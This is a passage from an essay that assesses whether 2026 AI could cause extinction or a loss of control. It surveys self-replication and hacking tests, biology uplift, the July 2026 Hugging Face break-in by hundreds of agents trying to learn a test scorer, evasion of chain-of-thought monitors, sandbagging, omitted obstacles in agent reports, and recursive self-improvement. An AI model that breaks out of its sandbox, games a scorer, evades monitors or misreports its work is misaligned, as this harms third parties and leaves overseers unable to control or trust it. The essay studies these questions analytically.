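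The simulated network had no one defending it and lacked the protective software that many companies run, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its scale, according to the safety document that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

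An AI that nobody could switch off would also have to spread across networks, because the owners of any one network could shut that network down. To replicate itself, it would have to obtain money and computing power, steal a copy of its own *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), install the copy on new machines, and keep it running there. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black and colleagues at the institute, tests these abilities with 86 tasks in 20 groups. In 15 of the groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that was true in 9 groups.

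The models could rent computers and write programs that copied themselves. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some companies require and to set up copies that would keep running for long. Black and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication. In December 2025, the institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that two newer models succeeded more than 60% of the time on its self-replication tests. It cautioned that an attempt was still unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

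That caution is now a year old and predates every model discussed in this section except the oldest. But a frontier model still needs expensive, specialised chips, whereas a worm such as Stuxnet can run on an ordinary office computer. A stolen copy of a model would have to run undetected in a data centre whose owner expects to be paid for the electricity. Success on separate parts of the job also does not show that a model could do them all in a row while people were looking for it. Public tests have not established whether the strongest models of late 2026 could do so.

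### Help with biology

Of the routes to extinction that RAND's researchers considered, they found engineered disease the hardest to dismiss. The most direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners with the physical laboratory work is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus.

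About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the group with the internet alone. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

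The trial gives some support to Xing's point about the Lego model without instructions, since advice did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. But it was too small to rule out a useful amount of help, and the participants used models from mid-2025. It also did not test trained biologists, who already have the manual skill and might gain more from better advice.

Companies rate newer models as more dangerous. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biology and chemistry, one level below the top. Mowshowitz doubts that the model deserves the top rating, but he isn't confident about this. He also worries about *sandbagging*, in which a model does worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities. On the SemiAnalysis test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat every other model in biology, which the firm attributed to looser safety filters rather than greater knowledge. Public models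 are therefore harmless partly because of their filters, which give no protection once someone removes them.

All of this concerns help with producing a pathogen. No published test shows that any AI could design one capable of causing extinction. But the companies' ratings do give reason to fear that AI could help someone cause an outbreak that kills a very large number of people.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

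An AI's conduct matters as well as its abilities. The most important case so far began on 11 July 2026, during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. Over three days, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. Its researchers have since spent much more time on safety and alignment, and OpenAI links part of the increase to the incident. METR investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

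One reading is that the agents were only trying to pass a test, and METR's evidence partly supports it. The agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Nothing METR published suggests that they were trying to hurt anyone. On this reading, the incident was a much larger case of the cheating METR had seen in GPT-5.6 Sol a month earlier, and it would be silly to treat it as the start of a machine revolt.

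The reading is probably right about the motive, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because an AI that pursues an ordinary goal by means its developers would have forbidden is already misaligned. Whatever their motive, the agents showed that they could combine their efforts across a supposed barrier and do real damage before their developer knew they were responsible.

The incident also shows the limits of the danger. It was not a loss of control in the sense used here, because OpenAI could stop the systems once it knew which ones were responsible. Investigators also had tens of thousands of the agents' messages to read. The agents' goal ended with the test and did not require control of the world, and the attack does not appear to have been the first step in a larger plan.

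As in OpenAI's July test, models broke rules in the alignment part of the SemiAnalysis test, violating at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials. A broken rule may be trivial, so the figure is a poor measure of severity. But it does suggest that instructions alone are weak constraints on an agent that has a target to reach.

### Hiding from the people in charge

An AI that planned to harm people would have to conceal the plan from those who test and monitor it. In findings quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in tests, so good test results are weaker evidence that it will behave well in real use.

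Many models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they act, and companies use other programs to search it for signs of trouble. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading this monitoring. Astra and a smaller model released with it were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Mowshowitz, who is generally alarmed by such results, accepts that for now, monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

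Published results are evidence that AI systems can evade a monitor when an experiment calls for it. They reveal little about whether the systems would do so unprompted to protect a secret aim, which is harder to study when the systems recognise tests. Outside testers often don't examine the question. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it had ten working days of access and concentrated on AI research. Its summary explicitly does not assess whether the model is aligned.

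### Running without people

Maintenance is the requirement that today's systems are furthest from meeting. Modern AI runs on chips that often fail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that while Meta was training a model on about 16,000 chips, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems accounted for about 78% of the stoppages.

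Software dealt with nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene substantially only three times. Such software can stop using a broken chip and restart the job on the others, but it cannot fit a new one, so each unrepaired failure leaves the system with less working hardware. An abandoned data centre that still had power and cooling might therefore decline gradually rather than stop at once. Power would probably fail first, since diesel generators can cover an interruption only while somebody brings diesel.

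Replacing the chips would be even harder. They come from a few extremely complicated factories, which depend on mines, chemical plants and specialist suppliers in many countries. AI can already help with the work done on a computer, such as chip design, where Claude Opus 5.5 led in SemiAnalysis's test. But a lot of physical work remains after the design is finished, both to make the chip and to build the power station it will need.

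Robots would have to do the rest. There is much less public evidence about robots than about software, but nobody has shown a group of robots that can keep a data centre, its power supply and its chip factory running without people, let alone repair one another while doing it. RAND fears that an AI could hijack existing robots, but this would not solve the problem, because hijacked robots would still need spare parts.

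### How the inability argument fares

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the broadest expert judgement on loss of control. It concludes that current systems lack the abilities to cause a loss of control, though they are improving at some of them, such as working autonomously. It also finds that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is in the future. The report appeared in February, before Claude Mythos Preview and five months before the attack on Hugging Face. Its conclusion still looks right, but AI systems are now closer to having the abilities they lacked then.

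In November, Mother Jones reported that most people who fear AI takeover still expected the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. Christiano, speaking for himself, was gloomier, though neither of the events he described would be extinction. He saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government.

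The verdicts below apply to the systems known to the public at the end of November 2026.

| Requirement | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that leads to everyone's death | Unknown | No test has found one, but models increasingly recognise tests |
| Long-range planning | Partly met | Week-long tasks with checkable answers, but poor results where the work needs judgement |
| Concealment | Partly met | Some success at evading monitors, but investigators could reconstruct the July attack |
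| Breaking into computers | Met for some real targets | The agents entered Hugging Face; success against the best defences remains unproven |
| Spreading beyond anyone's reach | Unknown | Models can do many of the parts; no public test shows the whole under real conditions |
| A weapon that could reach everyone | Unmet | AI may help with dangerous biology, but no published result comes near this |
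| Running without human maintenance | Unmet | Power, repairs and new chips all depend on human workers |

The inability argument succeeds against the claim that an AI of 2026 could exterminate humanity by itself, because the claim fails if the AI lacks even one thing it would need. The argument's strongest support is that even if tests have badly underestimated how well the best unreleased model can plan or hack, that model would still need electricians to keep it powered.

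The argument is weaker against the claim that an AI could take permanent control. Such an AI could have the people it ruled maintain it, so its need for human maintenance (the last row of the table) would not stop it. A sceptic would have to rely on current systems' failures of judgement, poor reliability and difficulty spreading unnoticed. These are good reasons to think no present system could take permanent control. But they are limits of software, which companies replace every few months, and some of the evidence for them comes from tests that the models may have recognised as tests.

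## What follows if today's AI is not an existential threat

As far as anyone can tell, sceptics are right that today's AI is not an existential threat, and the most prominent pessimists agree. Soares and Yudkowsky say that ChatGPT could not kill everyone, but they see no principled barrier to a breakthrough tomorrow that would produce AI smarter than people. It could equally be a decade away. They think history shows that it is much easier to predict a technology than to predict when it will arrive. They call chatbots "a pit stop" for companies that openly aim at superintelligence. That aim is weak evidence that the companies will succeed, but good evidence that they will not choose to stop at today's systems.

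If no present system can end humanity, the risk of extinction is no reason to switch off the systems people use now, and anyone who wants a burdensome restriction to prevent extinction has to argue from a forecast. But we can't infer from the lack of a present threat that the danger is far off. "No AI can end humanity today" was true in 1950, and it would still be true the day before the first dangerous system appeared.

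Readers argued over this point in the comments on *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a 2024 essay by an AI researcher who considers the risk real but too distant to justify slowing down. One reader compared the essay's position to saying on 5 March 2020, when Covid was spreading fast, that it was fine to go out for drinks. The researcher answered that people could have made the same argument in the 1950s, when a pause in computer science would have been a mistake. The reply is good because fast growth alone does not show when to act. However, a pause in the 1950s would have been a mistake because dangerous AI was decades away, and the essay gives no comparable estimate for its own time. Another reader asked whether its "foreseeable future" meant 3 years or 1,000. In terms of the flood wall example, the essay assumes that *T*, the time until the danger,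 is large, but never compares it with *L*, the time the protection takes to build.

### What a failed test leaves open

Public tests don't cover unreleased models, and they can miss abilities in the models they do cover, sometimes just by chance. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into a certain kind of system each time it tries. A test of ten attempts would record no success about 90% of the time. But if 700 copies tried once each, roughly the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face, the chance that at least one got in would be above 99.9%. This assumes the attempts are independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, though it could still be far above 1%.

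Better tools can have a similar effect. A model's weights may stay the same after its release, but programmers go on writing software that helps it search, keep notes and divide up work. The model can therefore later succeed at a task it failed in its safety tests.

Recognizing that it is being tested does not help a model pass a hard hacking test, so test recognition casts less doubt on results about skill than on results about behavior. But a model could still fail on purpose, which testers find difficult to rule out, so a reassuring result about software needs a margin for error. This does not affect the finding that AI depends on human electricians.

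### A worked example of lead time

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. A working month is about 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the time it takes to grow from *h* to *H* is

*t* = *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

Going from 12 hours to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. METR's January 2026 figures give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about seven months since 2019. A later estimate by the UK AI Security Institute is close to four months.

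| Doubling time | Wait for a one-month horizon | Date, counting from February 2026 | Extra wait for 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 | 6 months |
| 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 | 8 months |
| 7 months | 27 months | May 2028 | 14 months |

The last column assumes that the 80% horizon stays at a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude Mythos Preview, and so reaches any given length two doublings later. Errors in the starting point change the dates less than the choice of row does. If METR's horizons were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the dates would move by 1.2 doublings, or three and a half to eight and a half months.

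Laws often take longer than this. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, 40 months after the European Commission proposed it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Parliaments can act quickly, as Britain's did when it passed an emergency coronavirus law in under a week in March 2020, but by then the emergency was obvious to everyone.

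Safety methods can also be slow. In 2017, Christiano and his colleagues published a way to train AI from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of results and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. It became a key part of ChatGPT, which appeared five years later. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research funding agency ARIA, doubts that the science needed to guarantee that advanced AI is reliable will be ready in time, according to Antena 3's *Omenirea e într-o cursă contracronometru cu AI*, a Romanian account of his interview with The Guardian. He thinks measures to control and limit the damage might be ready. So *L* differs between protections, and a government that has started too late for one may still have time for another.

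The example of a one-month horizon supports the conclusion that AI could become much more capable in less time than some important protections take to build. It does not show that reaching that horizon would bring catastrophe. Many people can do software tasks that take a month, and they don't threaten humanity. The horizon doesn't measure what a system pursues or what it can reach in the physical world, and no known task length marks the point where danger begins. Danger can also grow while the horizon stays the same, for example if a company runs ten times as many agents with the same safeguards.

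### The case for waiting

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case against hurry in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet, technologies that changed the world over decades. A model can improve in months, but a hospital that wants to use it for anything important must rewrite its procedures, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. At each step, somebody can notice a problem and refuse. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, stresses that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They contrast their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents that are very good at AI research soon lead to superintelligence. In another essay, listed in their *At a glance*, they argue that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden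 impacts.

If they are right, *T* is long even for very capable AI, and societies can correct mistakes as they appear. Experience in programming gives their view some support. Narayanan recalls that a year ago many people expected software output to explode, and software engineers to become obsolete, once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies have now more or less reached that point, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

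The argument works best for AI that customers choose to adopt, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face. AI companies also face fewer of the usual delays, because they can use a new model in their own research as soon as they trust it.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that the present kind of AI will reach human-level intelligence. In a 2023 paper quoted by Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), he and Jacob Browning wrote that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". The Brookings article also cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The 2023 sentence no longer describes today's agents exactly, because their training also rewards them for completing tasks with tools. Even if LeCun is right about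 language models, that leaves more time to prepare only if their replacement is far off, and it may not be. A reader of the *Ten counter-arguments* essay pointed out that hardly anybody had heard of large language models in 2018.

That possibility also supports the sceptics, because safety work done too early may be designed for the wrong kind of AI. Amodei (2026), who now wants to slow down, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are close enough to the dangerous ones for extra time to be useful.

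Early work is sometimes useful, however. Christiano's team tested training from human feedback on simulated robots and video games, and the method later carried over to language models that did not exist at the time. It is less clear how well the method has worked. The introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says he believes that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them.

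Acting early can also do harm. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), LeCun considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger because people will get nearly everything they read through AI. Rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow would make that control more likely. This is a serious argument against some rules, such as expensive licences, but a much weaker one against research or emergency plans.

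Anyone who waits also has to keep checking whether waiting is still safe. In July 2025, the Brookings article said there was "still plenty of time" to work on alignment, because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. A year later, agents did all the engineering in two AI research studies, though the original researchers rejected the results. The advice may still have been right, but the reason given for it no longer held.

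### Recursive self-improvement

Waiting is safe only if there is time to react, and recursive self-improvement is the main reason to expect very little time. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. For decades this was a thought experiment. Scientific American reported that in October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "we are not yet at 'self-improving AI'", only at AI that improves bits of the next AI. By May 2026, he had reluctantly concluded in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) that AI research will be automated from end to end, and that what comes afterwards is almost impossible to forecast.

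Amodei now says that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry and has made AI advance drastically faster since about summer 2026. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This would be far less severe than extinction, but the period he worries about is soon, from March to September 2027, and includes the May 2027 date in the middle row of the table.

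The table assumes a constant doubling time. If the first doubling instead took four months and each later one took 80% as long as the one before, because better AI sped up the research, the 3.8 doublings would take about 11 months rather than 15. Mathematically, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 20 months, but shortages of chips, electricity and time for experiments would interrupt the acceleration long before then. After eight months, the horizon would be only about 24% longer than with steady doubling. METR's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half its central estimate to more than double, so an observer could be eight months into an intelligence explosion and unable to tell it from ordinary progress.

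So far, the evidence is against an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simpler model than Naam's, each unit of progress helps research enough to produce *g* further units, which produce *g*² more, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − *g*) while *g* is below 1, and has no limit once *g* reaches 1. Naam's estimate would put *g* at 0.1 to 0.2, which would add 11% to 25% to progress. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, and Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

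The loop is weak partly because it still depends on people. Der Spiegel (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's developers had to check AI-written code line by line, because the AI too often made up something that did not work. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task that somebody can specify, because people will still have to do the work between those tasks, which nobody knows how to specify. Anthropic's own chart of its research shows 0% at the highest level of automation.

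A bottleneck of this kind limits how fast research can go. If people must still do 10% of the work at their old pace, research can go at most 10 times faster, however fast the machines are. At 1%, the limit is 100 times. Automating the last few per cent of human work could therefore speed up research far more than all the earlier automation, and a company could do it quickly. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) prefer to keep people in the process by building AI that is good at doing research with them.

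Although Narayanan is sceptical, he thinks human control could break down when a closed loop runs without people, and that such loops are a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. This view fits awkwardly with the claim that no threshold of capability leads to sudden impacts. He could reply that a company decides whether to close the loop, that a government can forbid it, and that no model crosses such a threshold by itself.

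Amodei's proposal is close to Narayanan's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but asks for a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has begun by voluntarily waiting 14 days. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic has offered to slow to 85.

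Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, supposes for the sake of argument that a runaway process would pass through six more generations of models. The voluntary version's 14-day waits would then add up to 12 weeks. The legal version's waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, about the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The legal version might therefore provide useful time if every leading company obeyed it and used the time for safety, but the voluntary version would provide little.

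Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks it is time to pause. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he expects the basic disputes about AI's future and safety to remain open until it is too late to change course. He puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, but says the figure is meant to show how much is unresolved and is not precise. If he is right that the disputes will remain open, waiting for proof means deciding not to act. That does not establish that a pause is the right action, because people who cannot settle how dangerous AI is will also disagree about how much a pause would help.

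### Whether there will be a warning

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued against an assumption common among people who prefer to wait, that there will be a signal when it is time to stop. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors in the room ignored it. Nobody wants to be the one who panics, so each person looks to the others, sees them sitting calmly and stays seated too.

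In Yudkowsky's account, a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable. People may already suspect a fire, but once the alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He argues that there will be no such signal for AI. There may be warning signs, but people will always be able to argue about what they mean.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that people often act on a danger without any alarm, as evidence accumulates and worried people speak up. His argument also raises a problem for pessimists. If every sign of danger is open to dispute, some will be false, and someone who believes them all can never learn that the danger is absent.

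The break-in at Hugging Face was the clearest test of both views so far, and it changed some minds. A DT Next columnist heard Soares speak in May 2026 and decided that writing about AI as an existential threat would be premature at best, but did so in *Loss of control* after the July break-in. Amodei gives the break-in as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Christiano says recent events are roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something really bad. These responses favour Grace's view, since people in a position to act responded to evidence that others still dispute.

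Other observers see the same pattern as Yudkowsky. In *AI #155*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained in February that people dismiss a development as science fiction, shrug when it happens, and then pick something else that will supposedly never happen. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) cites a paper from the British think tank Chatham House arguing that only a major crisis will bring about global coordination on AI. He fears that even a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima would not be enough.

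One way around the problem is to agree on warning signs in advance, before anyone has a reason to explain them away. The sceptics have already suggested some. Naam's argument would fail if the feedback loop became 5 to 10 times stronger, and Narayanan would worry if a company closed the loop and took people out of it. An outside body with access to the companies could measure the loop's strength and watch for any company closing it. But a warning sign helps only if it leaves enough time to respond. A company might close the loop within weeks of deciding to, so a government that planned to respond with a law would need to have passed it already.

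## How often ideas dismissed as absurd turn out true

A government that wanted such a law in place would have to pass it while the danger still sounded like science fiction to many voters, and ridiculous to some. The *absurdity heuristic* is the habit of treating a claim as improbable because it sounds ridiculous. People who distrust the habit cite ideas that experts laughed at and that proved correct, while people who trust it cite predicted apocalypses that did not happen. Neither set of examples shows what share of ridiculed ideas turn out to be true, which is what we would need to know to settle the disagreement.

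### Four ideas that experts dismissed

In the eighteenth century, most educated Europeans thought that reports of stones falling from the sky were peasants' tales. After villagers at Lucé in France reported such a fall in 1768, a committee of the French Academy of Sciences that included the chemist Antoine Lavoisier examined the stone. The committee concluded in 1772 that lightning had struck an ordinary rock on the ground.

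Ernst Chladni, a German physicist best known for his work on sound, argued in a short book of 1794 that such stones came from space, as did certain large lumps of iron, and that they caused fireballs as they fell. According to the geologist Ursula Marvin's 1996 history of the episode, critics rejected this because Chladni relied on old eyewitness reports, which they regarded as folklore, and because he contradicted the accepted view that space beyond the Moon contained no small bodies. Four well-publicised falls between 1794 and 1798 helped his case. In 1802, the English chemist Edward Howard reported that stones from distant places resembled one another, differed from the rocks around them and contained nickel. The last serious doubters gave up in April 1803, when nearly 3,000 stones fell on L'Aigle in Normandy.

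Simon Newcomb, the leading American astronomer of his day, made a more mathematical case against powered flight in *McClure's Magazine* in 1901. He argued that large flying machines would be too heavy for their wings, because doubling every dimension of a machine gives its wings four times the area but makes it eight times as heavy. He expected the first successful flyer to carry nothing heavier than an insect. On 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, he asked in *The Independent* how a pilot could ever stop without dropping to the ground. A government-funded aircraft had fallen into the Potomac two weeks earlier.

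Newcomb's geometry was correct, but he left out speed. A wing's lift grows with its area and with the square of its speed. An aircraft with every dimension doubled therefore needs twice the lift from each square metre of wing, which it gets by flying about 41% faster. That makes large aircraft harder to build and land, but not impossible. The Wrights needed a light engine, better wings and a way to steer, none of which required new physics.

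The dismissal of spaceflight was a plain mistake. In 1920, the Smithsonian Institution publicized a paper in which the physicist Robert Goddard suggested that a rocket could reach the Moon. The New York Times replied in an editorial on 13 January that a rocket would have nothing to push against in a vacuum, and that Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools". But a rocket pushes against its own exhaust, as Newton's laws imply, and Goddard had already tested small rocket chambers in a near-vacuum. The newspaper published a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon.

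A. W. Bickerton, a retired chemistry professor, made a better argument against spaceflight in 1926. He calculated that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth, but a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500, so the explosive could not carry even itself away from the Earth. But most of a rocket's fuel doesn't have to escape. The rocket burns it early and leaves the exhaust behind, so only the small remainder has to reach escape velocity.

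Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, knew more about his subject than any of these critics knew about theirs. In September 1933, The Times of London reported his view that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Physicists at the time fired charged particles at nuclei, and nearly all the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist and refugee in London, read the report and soon thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever one struck it, the reaction could sustain itself. After 80 doublings, one neutron would become about 10²⁴, enough to split roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

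Nobody knew of such an element until German chemists split uranium in December 1938. In his memoirs, Szilard recalls that early in 1939 the physicist Isidor Rabi took the idea of a chain reaction to Enrico Fermi, a leading nuclear experimenter, who answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions, above all keeping the results from Germany. Fermi ran the first chain reaction, in Chicago, in December 1942.

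When Fermi answered "Nuts!", he meant a one-in-ten chance, the same figure that Hubinger gave for human extinction when he wanted to raise the alarm. Ridicule may therefore reveal little about how likely the speaker thinks something is.

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided mistakes of this kind into two types. In a *failure of nerve*, someone has all the relevant facts but will not accept the conclusion they lead to. In a *failure of imagination*, someone reasons well from the known facts but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Newcomb and the critics of spaceflight are among Clarke's examples of the first, and Rutherford is an example of the second. Chladni's critics are somewhere between the two, because they had plenty of testimony that stones fell but did not yet have Howard's chemical evidence.

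Failures of nerve are easier to correct than failures of imagination, because anybody can redo the calculation. The only general precaution against failures of imagination is to leave some probability for undiscovered facts, and this can be abused, since an undiscovered fact could make any claim true. Soares's appeal to unnamed weapons relies on that possibility. Szilard had a stronger case because he could say exactly what was missing, an element that gives out more neutrons than it takes in, and other physicists could look for it. Researchers can similarly test recursive self-improvement by measuring the strength of its feedback loop, but they cannot test for Soares's weapons.

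### Catastrophes that never came

One of the best-known failed predictions is from *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death". The decade had terrible famines, including in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but nothing on that scale, and the world's death rate fell. The programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed many futurists' track records, found that Ehrlich later changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s" in the text, and later still denied ever making predictions.

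Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, by Ben Landau-Taylor, places Ehrlich in a series of predicted apocalypses that began after the First World War. In 1932, the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers did burn cities in the Second World War, but by Landau-Taylor's estimate the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. After 1950, people feared "cobalt bombs" that would make the whole planet radioactive, but nobody built one. In the 1970s, they feared that industry would run out of metals or poison the world.

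Landau-Taylor argues that in each case, intellectuals showed that a disaster was possible in principle, and then they or their popularisers claimed it was coming soon. When the disaster hasn't arrived after twenty or thirty years, the public loses interest, even though nobody has refuted the claim. He thinks AI is the latest in the series. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* also makes this comparison, setting the fear of AI beside a list of predicted dates for the end of the world.

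Some of the warnings in Landau-Taylor's series have not clearly failed. He considers nuclear winter largely discredited, but some climate modellers disagree, and no large nuclear war has tested the theory. He cites *The Limits to Growth* (1972) for the fears about metals and pollution, but the collapse in its main scenario comes in the twenty-first century and could still happen. He also accepts that technology's destructive power keeps growing and that each warning should be judged on its technical merits.

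How much the series counts against AI warnings depends on which past warnings they resemble. *On AI Doom*, a 2026 essay, examines who was worried in each of the usual examples. Members of the public telephoned the physics laboratory CERN in tears because they feared its new particle collider would create a black hole, but physicists did not take the danger seriously. Biologists did worry about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, and paused some experiments in 1974. But they did not expect extinction, and within about a year they had agreed on safety rules and resumed. According to the essay, nuclear weapons are the only earlier case in which experts seriously feared for the human race over a long period, and people have worked hard ever since to prevent nuclear war.

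There have been many popular prophecies of doom, and almost all have failed. A narrower comparison, with only the lasting fears among specialists, leaves a single case that is still open, which is too little to calculate a failure rate. This comparison is more relevant to AI, but the essay's criteria for it were chosen after the results were known.

Unlike a famine, an extinction would leave nobody to record that the warning had come true, so any list of past extinction warnings contains only failures, whether the dangers were large or small. A columnist in The American Conservative, who practised hiding under a wooden desk from Soviet missiles as a child, admits in *Will AI Kill Us All?* that a lifetime of such warnings has made him sceptical. He still concludes that their failure does not entitle him to dismiss the warning about AI, and he asks the scientists to be much more specific about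 what they fear.

### Whether an averted disaster was a false alarm

People may have prevented some predicted disasters by heeding the warnings. Landau-Taylor himself attributes the end of choking smog and acid rain to filters and other measures that most rich countries required, at considerable cost.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, whether the forecast was wrong depends on what the forecaster said. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer if factories kept making them. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed two years later to cut production, and the worst of the damage never happened. That doesn't refute the warning, which was conditional on continued production. Ehrlich, by contrast, wrote that the famines would come "in spite of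 any crash programs". Plant breeders may deserve much of the credit for preventing mass starvation, but Ehrlich was still wrong because he had said that nobody could prevent it.

People who predict disaster can abuse this distinction by crediting their warning whenever no disaster comes. The ozone case is convincing because the hole appeared before the cuts, which is evidence independent of the good outcome. The case of the "millennium bug", a flaw that made old software misread the year 2000, is less clear. *On AI Doom* puts the cost of repairs at $300–600 billion and says many systems would otherwise have failed, although much of the public came to think the danger had been a hoax. The repairs and the mockery both had some justification, because the warning that computers would fail was sound but the bestselling books that predicted the collapse of society had little basis.

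### Why famous cases mislead

Three years after the French Academy's committee explained away the stone from Lucé, the Academy announced that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines or attempts to square the circle. It now dismissed such claims as a matter of policy, without looking at the evidence. It was right, and two and a half centuries later no such machine works. Books about scientific pride tell the story of the stones much more often than the story of the machines, because stories about cranks who were wrong are dull.

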